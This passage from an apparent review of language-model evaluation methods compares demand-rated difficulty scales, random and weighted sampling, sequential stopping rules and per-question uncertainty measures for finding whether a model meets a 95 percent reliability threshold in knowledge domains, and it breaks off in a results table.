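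Psychometricians already combine adaptive testing with diagnosis by skill when testing people. For language models, *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the combination as future work.

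## The case for scales based on what questions demand

Every adaptive test described so far estimates a question's difficulty from other test-takers' answers, so the estimate depends on who they were. This is true even of Truong and colleagues' formula, which predicts difficulty from a question's wording, because they trained it on the answers of 172 models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that difficulty should depend on what a question requires of anyone who answers it, such as undergraduate chemistry or a long chain of deductions.

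Supporters of these scales mainly argue that language models change too fast for a test to be calibrated on other models' answers. Psychologists can calibrate a test on this year's adults and use it on next year's, because the two groups are much alike. Language models change so quickly that two factor analyses, published months apart, disagreed about how many underlying abilities they have. If difficulty comes from the question alone, a tester can measure one model without knowing how any other model did. The company with forty domains would not need hundreds of models' answers before testing its first model.

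### Rating a question

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) with three examples per level. Eleven cover general capacities such as logical reasoning, reading comprehension and attention. Five cover knowledge: natural sciences, applied sciences and professions, formal sciences, social sciences and humanities, and everyday knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. A nineteenth number, on a different scale, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

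Apart from everyday knowledge, the levels of the knowledge scales follow the stages of schooling:

| Level | Stage | Natural sciences | Applied sciences and professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Living things need food, water and air | Washing hands |
| 2 | Middle school | The water cycle | First aid for minor injuries |
| 3 | High school | The ideal gas law | Legal terms such as "plaintiff" |
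| 4 | Undergraduate | Molecular orbital theory | Fundamentals of clinical assessment |
| 5+ | Graduate | String theory | Gene therapy techniques |

GPT-4o rated the questions. For each scale, it received the rubric and the question, with instructions to reason step by step and end with a whole number from 0 to 5. It rated one medical question 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for formal sciences and 0 for everyday knowledge.

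Zhou and colleagues collected 21,996 questions from existing benchmarks and discarded those with doubtful answer keys, unclear wording or answers that were hard to grade. The remaining 16,108 questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and have almost 290,000 ratings in total.

### From answers to an ability

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek then answered all the items. To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues kept only the items on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. The question about the 58-year-old man counts towards level 5 of applied sciences but not level 4 of natural sciences, because a model that fails it may lack the medical knowledge. They calculated the share of right answers at each level and fitted the two-parameter curve to these shares, with the demand level in place of item difficulty. The tested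 model's ability, θ, is again the level at which it succeeds half the time. The slope, a, now describes the tested model, which has a separate slope on every scale, whereas in an ordinary adaptive test it describes an item and testers know it in advance from calibration.

Llama 3.1 405B got 62 percent of 3,785 natural science items right, and its ability in that domain was 4.3. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level-5 items, the percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. The number of hard questions in a test therefore affects an ability on these scales much less than it affects a percentage.

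The 15 profiles also show why a single score can mislead. Ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained mainly in logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding, so a small reasoning model could do well on hard puzzles and still lack facts a pharmacist needs.

### An invented knowledge profile

Suppose the company tests a model this way and gets the abilities and slopes below. Solving the two-parameter formula for P = 0.95 gives a limit of θ − 2.94/a, the highest demand level at which the model is right 95 percent of the time.

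| Knowledge scale | Ability θ | Slope a | Percent right at level 2 | At level 3 | At level 4 | 95 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 5.0 | 2.0 | over 99 | 98 | 88 | 3.5 |
| Everyday knowledge | 4.8 | 1.2 | 97 | 90 | 72 | 2.3 |
| Formal sciences | 4.6 | 1.6 | 98 | 93 | 72 | 2.8 |
| Applied sciences | 4.4 | 1.0 | 92 | 80 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Social sciences | 4.2 | 0.8 | 85 | 72 | 54 | 0.5 |

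This is a knowledge boundary expressed as a difficulty limit for each scale, and finding it requires no calibrating models, provided that success falls steadily as demand rises. The company could trust the model with natural science up to high-school level, with applied science only at elementary level, and with social science not at all.

The five abilities all lie between 4.2 and 5.0, but the limits run from 0.5 to 3.5, mostly because the slopes differ. The company would therefore learn little about where the model is 95 percent reliable from a radar chart of abilities, the usual way to display such profiles. The flat curve for social sciences is realistic, since Zhou and colleagues found that success changed least sharply with level on that scale.

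### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest (a large set of decision trees) for each model to predict this from the 19 numbers alone. They compared it with a random forest that used numerical representations of the question's words and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict the result from the question's text.

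The table reports AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

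| Measure | Questions predicted | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | From familiar tasks | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| | From new tasks | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| | From new benchmarks | 3.7 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

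The demand ratings have little advantage in AUROC on familiar tasks, but they perform much better on unfamiliar ones. The company needs good performance on unfamiliar tasks because its users will not ask benchmark questions. Training with the ratings also took only 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, while training the fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

The results are weaker for the best models. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the strongest of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items. Today's models are stronger than o1, so the shortage will be worse for them.

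Some of the predictive power comes from features of a question other than the knowledge and reasoning it demands. A predictor that used only a question's unusualness, length and guessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks. Formal sciences was the only knowledge scale among the six most useful inputs.

The ability profile alone also predicts less well than the random forest. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that compares each ability with the matching demand and combines the results. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of about 11 points. Some of that error probably comes from giving every curve the same slope. An error of 11 points is far too large for a 95 percent threshold, so the company would do better to use the trained predictor than the profile alone.

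The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a headline figure of about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably an AUROC rather than accuracy in the usual sense, since the 2025 preprint reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the items correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71 percent accurate.

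*Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) used the ratings for another purpose, to check what tests of reasoning about time measure. One such test has an "arithmetic" part and a "semantic" part about the order of events. The semantic part had 679 items that needed at least level 3 in quantitative reasoning, while the arithmetic part had only 41. A company that chose test questions by the benchmark's name could easily measure the wrong thing.

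### Does the rating depend on the rater?

This calibration doesn't use other models' results, but it relies on GPT-4o to rate what each question requires. If GPT-4o misjudges those requirements, every ability measured on that scale will be off.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the study's authors rated 900 question-and-scale pairs, with three people rating each pair, and settled large disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would give. On a six-level scale, that corresponds to a typical difference of roughly 0.9 levels. Agreement was lowest on the applied sciences scale, which covers medicine and law, at 0.75, or a typical difference of about 1.2 levels. Errors of that size would make high-school and undergraduate questions hard to tell apart.

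GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and the ratings predicted its results better than any other model's. Perhaps it rated questions as more demanding when it was likely to get them wrong. The effect can't be large, though, because the ratings predicted Llama 3.1 405B's results almost as well (0.87, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4o).

Because a different rater may give different levels, Abbood and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rate questions and compared its ratings with GPT-4o's. Testers can keep results comparable by using one rater throughout, but if that rater is GPT-4o, a limit of 3.5 depends on how GPT-4o rates questions.

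### Are the levels evenly spaced?

The fitted curve treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 4 to level 5. Zhou and colleagues also intended a demand of 4 to be twice a demand of 2. As a rule of thumb, they placed a question at level 3 if about 1,000 randomly chosen people are needed for a 95 percent chance that at least one gets it right. Each further level multiplies that number by ten.

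This rule does not fit their own examples well. It implies that only about 3 people in 1,000 can answer a level-3 question, yet Newton's laws of motion are a level-3 example, and far more people have learned them. It also implies that only about one person in four can answer a level-1 question, although nearly everyone knows that living things need food. The levels are probably in the right order, but there is little reason to think they are equally spaced.

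Whether the levels are evenly spaced hardly matters for the random forest, because decision trees use only the order of the levels. It matters more for abilities and limits, which come from the curve. The company can partly avoid the problem by looking at the actual success rate at each level. A 98 percent success rate on level-3 questions, for example, doesn't depend on how far level 3 is from level 4.

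The top of the scale is harder to repair. Level 5+ runs from graduate coursework to questions that almost nobody can answer, and the best models already got many of these items right. An ability score above 5 is therefore an extrapolation, and it also depends on an assumption built into the fit that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the 5+ items into levels 5 to 10.

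### Five knowledge scales for forty domains

The scale for applied sciences and professions covers pharmacology, contract law and tax accounting, along with education, agriculture and most of engineering. A single limit for the whole scale would not give the company the separate verdicts it wants. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of level-3 questions right in six professions and 85 percent in tax accounting. With equal numbers of questions from each, its average is 97 percent, and it passes in all seven, including tax accounting.

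The levels are also coarse within a profession. A common drug interaction and a rare one may both require graduate training, but a model is more likely to know the one that appears in thousands of documents. The scale for unusual tasks may capture some of this difference, though it measures how familiar the question is rather than how widely known the fact is.

Zhou and colleagues reply that they chose broad scales because specialities are endless, and that others can add more. The company could write a pharmacology rubric with its own examples or, more simply, keep the applied-science scale and fit a separate curve to the pharmacology questions. Either way, it would need enough pharmacology questions at every level, so it would have to do much of the work the method was meant to avoid.

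### Adaptive selection by demand level

Zhou and colleagues suggest that adaptive testing could work with their ratings, though they did not try it. A simple version would start at level 3 and settle near the level where the model succeeds half the time.

The information formula gives an estimate of how many questions adaptive selection is likely to save. In the invented profile, the applied-science curve has an ability of 4.4 and a slope of 1. If the tester already knows the slope, estimating the ability with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 109 questions spread evenly over levels 1 to 5, but only 67 if all of them are at level 4. For natural sciences, where the slope is 2, the corresponding numbers are 53 and 16. Adaptive selection would therefore save between 40 and 70 percent of the questions, with larger savings on steeper curves. All of these counts are far smaller than the 16,108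 items in the full set, or the 6,179 in a reduced version that gave nearly the same profiles.

However, the tester doesn't know the slope in advance, and the 95 percent limit depends heavily on it. For applied sciences, the limit is 1.5 if the slope is 1, but it would be 0.7 if the slope were 0.8 and 1.9 if the slope were 1.2. A question at exactly the 50 percent level gives no information about the slope. An adaptive test that chooses questions near that level would therefore measure ability efficiently, but it would also need to include many easier questions to find the limit the company wants to know.

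*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to an experiment. It used 16 of the demand ratings to pick a varied subset of the 28,659 questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, then estimated each model's score on the whole collection. Every model gets the same subset, so the test isn't adaptive. The table compares the average error of *Scales++*, in percentage points, with that of a method that used a response model fitted to the answers of 300 earlier models.

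| Questions asked | Random | Response model | Demand ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Choosing 71 questions by demand reduces the error by a quarter compared with choosing them at random, but with 143 or more questions it makes almost no difference. Choosing by demand helped more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, where a 1 percent sample had an error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random choice. This comparison covered only six models, but it suggests that GPT-4o can usefully rate the demands of questions that are too hard for it to answer.

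The clearer saving is in preparation. Rating a question took 16 calls to GPT-4o, whereas the response model required answers from 300 models. Bean and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate the ratings, and it rated all the leaderboard's questions in under 20 minutes. A company with private questions and no record of other models' answers could start testing almost at once.

An adaptive test would also need questions that make one high demand and few others, and these are scarce. Among 8,530 questions about time, Abbood and colleagues found only 15 in which quantitative reasoning was the single highest demand, or 1,288 if ties count. They had to leave natural-science knowledge out of their ability estimates because only 25 questions were usable. If a model fails a question that demands both level-4 law and level-4 logic, the tester can't tell which one it lacked, or which kind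 of question to ask next.

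## The case for random samples from each domain

An adaptive test needs a response model that fits, and a demand scale needs a rater that judges questions well. A random sample needs neither. A tester draws 200 pharmacology questions at random from a large bank, counts the right answers and reports the share. If the language model gets 180 right, its estimated accuracy is 90 percent, with a standard error of

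√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021

so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 86 to 94 percent. Anyone who knows the two counts can check this with a pocket calculator. Checking an ability estimate takes the item parameters and the answers of all the calibrating models.

The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the tester might have drawn equals the model's accuracy on the whole bank. This holds for any model, including one that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. The calculator that multiplies only even numbers has no difficulty limit, but a random sample can still estimate its success rate. The company with forty domains would draw a separate sample from each, since one sample from a combined bank might include very few questions from the smaller domains.

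People who favour random samples accept that some questions are more informative than others. They object that methods for exploiting those differences rely on data from old models, while the company wants to test a new one.

### Fifty questions and the answers of earlier models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from at most 50 of its questions. They used 19 benchmarks, with complete results for at least 84 models on each. They gave every method all the answers from some "source" models, but only 50 answers from each "target" model. They then measured the average gap between estimated and true scores, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

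The simplest method averages the scores on 50 randomly chosen questions. Other methods group similar questions and pick one from each group, or fit a response model. Zhang and colleagues also tried a random sample where they used regression on the source models' results to estimate how much each of the 50 answers should count towards the predicted full score.

One experiment used randomly chosen source models, so the source and target models were alike. Another used the weakest half of the models as sources and the best 30 percent as targets, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

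| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | 100 | 200 | Stronger models, 50 questions | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Response model (best version) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Weighted estimator (AIPW) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

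When the models were alike, regression on 50 random questions cut the gap by 37 percent on average. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the best one raised the reduction only to 42 percent, so the choice of questions mattered much less than how the method used the answers.

With stronger models, the same regression's error was about three times that of the plain average. Asking more questions hardly helped, which suggests bias rather than chance. The regression was fitted only to weak models, so it probably pulls a strong model's estimate towards their scores. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average here, but the response model came close and did far better than regression. The response model also used a fixed set of questions for every model, so the study is only indirect evidence about adaptive tests.

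Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a plain random sample with twice as many questions beats every other method, even when the models are alike. This is right for stronger models, but their averages don't support it for similar ones, where 100 random questions left a gap of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for regression on 50.

### A correction that survives bad predictions

The method that held up is augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which comes from the statistics of missing data. For each target model, it fits a regression to the 50 answers, using the source models' results on a question to predict whether the target model gets it right. It then uses those predictions only to adjust the sample average. With n questions asked out of N in the bank, the formula simplifies to

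estimate = average on asked questions + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for unasked questions − average prediction for asked questions)

Suppose the bank has 1,000 questions and the model gets 42 of 50 right, or 84 percent. The predictions average 85 percent for the questions asked and 80 percent for the rest. The sample was probably a little easy, so the estimate drops to 84 + 0.95 × (80 − 85), or about 79 percent.

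If every prediction is 10 points too low, both averages fall by 10 and the correction stays the same. If the regression has learned nothing and predicts the same value for every question, the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain average. Ordinary regression lacks this protection because it uses the predictions themselves as the estimate.

AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger, but the gain was only 13 percent with 50 questions and 2 percent with 200, compared with 30 and 12 percent for similar models. The gain depends on the correlation between AIPW's predictions and the model's actual results. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the typical error by about 13 percent, and a correlation of roughly 0.7 cuts it by 30 percent.

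On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 questions was more accurate on average than a plain sample of 100, but less accurate for the models least like the source models. AIPW will therefore probably help a company most when it is testing a minor update to a familiar model, and least when it is testing a new kind of model.

### BestRand and unlucky samples

A random sample can be too easy or too hard by chance, which tends to skew many models' scores at once. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, trace this to the similarity between models. Developers use overlapping training data and similar designs, so their models tend to fail the same questions. A sample with too many easy questions therefore raises nearly every score, and testing more models on it doesn't average the error away. This does little harm to a ranking, but with a 95 percent threshold,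 a series of models that should fail could all pass on one easy sample.

Their remedy, BestRand, draws many random samples and keeps the most typical one. To choose 100 questions, the tester would:

1. Draw a pool of 400 questions at random and have five "probe" models answer them.
2. Calculate each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random sets of 100 questions from the pool and calculate the probe models' scores on each, using the answers already collected.
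4. Keep the set on which the five scores are closest to their pool averages.

The preparation costs 2,000 answers per domain, or 80,000 for forty domains, but the company can reuse the chosen questions for every later model.

Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on the 44 that consist of text.

| Method | 2% of questions asked | 10% | 50% |
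|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 7.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| TinyBenchmarks (response model) | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| ZipBench (clusters of questions) | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| BestRand | 6.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

BestRand's errors are about 16 percent smaller than those of a plain random sample, roughly the improvement that 40 percent more random questions would give. Its larger benefit is that, compared with the other three methods, it halved the chance of an error as large as those from the worst random samples.

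The comparison is a little unfair to TinyBenchmarks, because each method had only five models to learn from. TinyBenchmarks originally used about 300, according to *MINCE* (2026), which also found random samples about as good as stratified or clustered ones. But BestRand still matched the best alternatives when Ling and colleagues supplied hundreds of models. When they prepared the tests with weak models and used them on strong ones, BestRand's average error was 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for a plain sample and about 2.4 for both TinyBenchmarks and ZipBench.

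### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

A model that is right only 70 percent of the time should fail quickly. The test could check after every batch of questions and stop once the whole interval is on one side of the threshold, as a pass-or-fail adaptive test does, but each check adds another chance that the interval misses the true value. A single 95 percent interval misses it 5 percent of the time. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses it is about 14 percent, and with ten it is about 19 percent.

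Clinical trials have the same problem, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) borrows their solution, group sequential testing. The tester decides in advance how many times to check the results and widens every interval so that the total risk of error stays at 5 percent. The paper uses the version the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, which widens all the intervals equally. With five checks, each interval extends 2.41 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

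One of their stopping rules is the threshold rule the company needs. They tried a similar rule on 206 models that answer questions about images. It dropped any model clearly below 60 points and measured the others to within 2 points. This took 30 percent of the questions in the full benchmark, compared with 50 percent without the 60-point cut-off.

In the main result, the method needs 80 percent fewer questions to reach an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points. But the full benchmark has 14,400 questions, so the shortened test still has nearly 2,900. The method also assumes that errors roughly follow a normal distribution. That is doubtful at the company's threshold, since a model that is right 95 percent of the time makes only about five mistakes in the first 100 questions.

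Newer methods let the tester check the results after every answer, without planning the checks in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through betting. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets that a model is right less than 95 percent of the time. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.895, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 3. If the model's accuracy is exactly 95 percent, the game is fair, because 0.95 × 0.895 + 0.05 × 3 is about 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore fail the model as soon as the bettor has $20, with at most a 5 percent risk of failing a model that is right at least 95 percent of the time. A model that is right 85 percent of the time would typically fail after 40 or 50 questions. To get an interval for the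 model's accuracy, the tester runs a similar game for every possible accuracy and keeps the values for which the bettor has not yet reached $20.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses this approach, and fills in the unasked questions with guesses that it corrects much as AIPW does. It reached its target precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer questions than the methods it was compared with. It also separates the error from asking only part of the bank from the error that arises because the bank is a sample of what users might ask. The second error remains even when the model has answered every question. For a bank of 1,000 questions, the formula in *CELEUS*, which allows for the worst case, adds about 4.7 points on each side if half of the 5 percent risk is assigned to this second error. The margin from the ordinary standard error is about 1.4 points when the model's accuracy is 95 percent, which could still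 decide whether a model passes.

### Bayesian stopping and its coverage

A Bayesian test starts with a prior distribution for the model's accuracy and updates it after each answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrow enough. It doesn't need a calibrated item bank. In nine trials, it would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the planned work and changed the score by 0.6 points on average.

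However, the plan included a lot of work, with about 200 questions asked ten times each, and repeating a question usually adds less information about a domain than asking a new one. For answers scored right or wrong, the saving was 59 to 84 percent.

The review of statistical practice notes that Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by repeated looks at the data only under specific conditions. Bayesians often argue more broadly that they can look as often as they like, because the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the answers. Pilditch reports a related weakness. The program guarantees a narrow interval, but in simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time.

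Two of optstop's settings also don't suit a reliability threshold. A test could stop with an interval from 92.5 to 97.4 percent, which is narrow enough but doesn't settle whether the model meets the threshold. The settings also call for extra caution when a model almost never succeeds, because a rare success at a dangerous task is important. The company is worried about rare failures, so it would want the same caution when a model almost always succeeds.

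### Accuracy and ability as rival definitions

So far, the full-benchmark score has served as the true value that a short test is meant to estimate. People who favour adaptive tests can object that this score is the wrong target. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that the two sides are measuring different things. Averaging the answers, as in classical test theory, treats capability as the expected share of right answers on some collection of questions, while item response theory treats it as a hidden quantity that produces the answers.

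Two models with equal accuracy can have different abilities. Suppose four questions are equally difficult, but two have a discrimination of 2 and two have a discrimination of 0.5. One model gets only the first two right, and another gets only the last two right. Both score 50 percent, but under the two-parameter model their most probable abilities are 0.86 and −0.86, because right answers to more discriminating questions count for more. Similarly, the two models with equal scores on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6.

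Jo and Wilson compared the two definitions on seven small models and eight tasks, and the rankings mostly agreed. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, yet a higher ability on the word-category task because that task had harder questions. Jo and Wilson regard neither definition as correct in general.

For the company, accuracy is the more natural measure. If two models each answer 95 percent of its users' pharmacology questions correctly, users get the same number of wrong answers from both, whatever the models' abilities. Ability becomes useful when the questions change. If users start asking harder questions, accuracy on last year's mix won't predict the new success rate, but an ability estimate can if the response model is right.

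Jo and Wilson also point out that neither approach by itself removes the error that comes from question wording. Language models are sensitive to wording, and a benchmark usually contains one wording of each question, often from the same small group of writers. A random sample of those questions can't show how the model would do if users phrased them differently. Jo and Wilson therefore test several wordings and calculate the error bar by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's wordings together.

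### Easy questions and rare topics

Supporters of adaptive tests reply that random samples waste most of their questions. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, it will answer about 190 questions correctly in a sample of 200, including many that every recent model gets right. Such questions count towards accuracy, so a tester can't delete them, but asking a few of them may be enough.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, found a way to do this while still sampling at random. Their method uses earlier models' answers and the new model's answers so far to predict the chance p that the new model will answer each question correctly. It then draws questions at random, with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)) in the simplest version. A question with p = 0.5 is then 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as one with p = 0.95. To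 correct for this, the method gives less weight to questions it is more likely to draw. Bad predictions widen the interval, but it remains valid with a large enough sample.

Wu and colleagues tested 2,200 models using the answers of 2,200 older ones. The results were as precise as those from a plain random sample four to five times as large, and the intervals were as dependable for the newest models as for the rest. This gain is much larger than the one Zhang and colleagues found, but Wu and colleagues had a far larger history, and their newer models were not always stronger than the older ones. Their smallest test on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,000 questions, still used 300. With almost no history the gain was modest, and they say that without any useful prior information the method can't be expected to beat uniform sampling. A company with new, private questions would start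 with little or no such history.

Choosing questions unevenly can also work less well than sampling them uniformly. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combined the same kind of prediction with intervals that stay valid after every answer. Uniform sampling sometimes narrowed the intervals faster than more elaborate rules for choosing questions. When a rule makes some questions very unlikely to be chosen, those that are chosen get very large weights, and the betting used to build the intervals has to be more cautious.

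The other complaint is that random samples contain too few questions on rare topics. If 2 percent of pharmacology questions concern rare drug interactions, a random sample of 200 contains about four of them, and four right answers are weak evidence that the model knows the topic. The proportions in the question bank may also be wrong. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) points out that full benchmarks can over-represent some domains, and a random sample will tend to repeat the imbalance.

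The usual remedy is to sample each topic separately and weight the results afterwards. Suppose the model correctly answers 98 of 100 questions on common drugs and 70 of 100 on rare interactions. If 98 percent of users' questions are about common drugs and 2 percent are about rare interactions, its weighted accuracy is 0.98 × 98 + 0.02 × 70, or 97.4 percent. The model passes, but the company also learns not to use it for rare interactions. This method only works for topics that someone has thought to label, and dividing each of forty domains into five topics would require 200 samples. An adaptive test has the same problem unless it takes topics into account when selecting questions.

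## The case for judging each question separately

Dividing a domain into topics helps only if a model's knowledge varies by topic. Some researchers doubt that it does. They think every domain contains both facts a model has learned and facts it hasn't, so a model may be right about one rare drug interaction and wrong about the next. If they are right, a tester can find out which answers to trust only by looking at how the model behaves on each question.

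Such a boundary could let a company use a model that falls far short of 95 percent overall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a set of hard factual questions from health, law, business and other fields. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score (percent right minus percent wrong) of 54, and it gives a wrong answer to 11 percent of the questions it doesn't get right. These figures imply that it is right on about 59 percent of all questions and wrong on about 5 percent. It declines to answer most of the rest. When it does answer, it is therefore right about 93 percent of the time.

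*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the benchmark, which told models that declining to answer was better than answering wrongly. GPT-5 got 39 percent of the questions right and answered 81 percent of the others wrongly, so it gave wrong answers to about half of the questions overall.

### With and without an answer key

A tester can judge how well a model knows a fact by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. If the tester has an answer key, the measure is the share of right answers. Without a key, the tester can only measure how often the answers agree, assuming that they vary more when the model is making them up.

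*Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of estimate by using each to train two small models to decide when to answer alone and when to call a tool, such as a search engine. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B searched for 42 percent of the questions and got 91 percent right after training with the answer key. After training on agreement, it searched for 25 percent and got 77 percent right. When scores counted tool use against the model, the answer key gave better results in all 12 comparisons. The models trained on agreement had probably learned to trust answers that were consistent but wrong.

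An answer key covers only questions whose answers someone already knows, and most users' questions are not among them. Being sure about a single question also takes many repetitions. A model that answers a question correctly 75 percent of the time will still get it right ten times out of ten in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts. Ruling out a success rate below 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes 59 right answers in a row.

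### Ten answers to two questions

Suppose a tester asks a model two pharmacology questions ten times each. The first is which drug reverses an overdose of the blood thinner heparin (protamine). The second is which vitamin doctors give with the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to prevent nerve damage (vitamin B6). The model's answers in this example are hypothetical.

| | Heparin | Isoniazid |
|---|---|---|
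| Answers | Protamine 7, vitamin K 2, idarucizumab 1 | Vitamin B12 10 |
| Share right (needs the key) | 70% | 0% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 70% | 100% |
| Semantic entropy | 1.16 bits | 0 bits |

Semantic entropy is a common measure of disagreement. The tester groups answers that mean the same thing, finds the share p of answers in each group, and adds up −p log₂ p over the groups. The sum is zero when all the answers agree.

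With a cutoff of 90 percent agreement, the tester would trust the model on isoniazid and not on heparin. According to the answer key, this is backwards, because the model is always wrong about isoniazid and its most common answer about heparin is right. More samples wouldn't help, because a hundred answers of "vitamin B12" would only make the wrong answer look more certain. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains, this kind of entropy compares an answer only with the model's other possible answers, not with the facts.

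### Knowledge Boundary Discovery

Wang and Lu also do without an answer key, and their method, Knowledge Boundary Discovery, writes its own questions. It works in a loop:

1. GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, writes questions on a topic, and a reinforcement-learning agent picks one. The agent usually picks the question it expects to earn the most reward, but sometimes picks at random.
2. The target model answers. The program calculates the entropy E of the answer from the probabilities the target gave to possible words.
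3. The program converts E into a probability that the question is inside the boundary, 1 / (1 + e^−β(T − E)), where T is a threshold and β sets how sharp the boundary is.
4. The agent receives a reward equal to the change in entropy since the previous question, |E_previous − E_current|, and updates its estimate of which questions pay off.
5. The round of questions ends once the entropy falls below the threshold.

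The tests used three small, old models: ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM3-6B and a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Across more than 2,000 answers, most entropies were either 40 or below, which Wang and Lu count as inside the boundary, or 170 or above, which they count as outside. About 20 percent fell in between.

The sample questions suggest that this clean split reflects how open-ended a question is more than what the model knows. "Are there limits to human creativity?" had an entropy of 211, and a question about the future challenges of telemedicine had 206. Both call for an essay rather than a fact the model might lack. The entropy of a single word choice can't exceed about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, so values near 200 must add up the uncertainty over many words, and long answers will tend to score higher. On the other side of the boundary, "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian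 War?" had an entropy of 27. Russia and Persia fought several wars, which ended with different treaties, so the target was confident about a question that has no single right answer. An answer key would probably have exposed the problem.

Wang and Lu tested their entropy measure on three human-made datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The table gives the percentage handled correctly.

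| Dataset | Answerable | Unanswerable | Average | Best average of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 61.4 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 61.5 |
| Sware | 76.7 | 56.5 | 66.6 | 63.0 |
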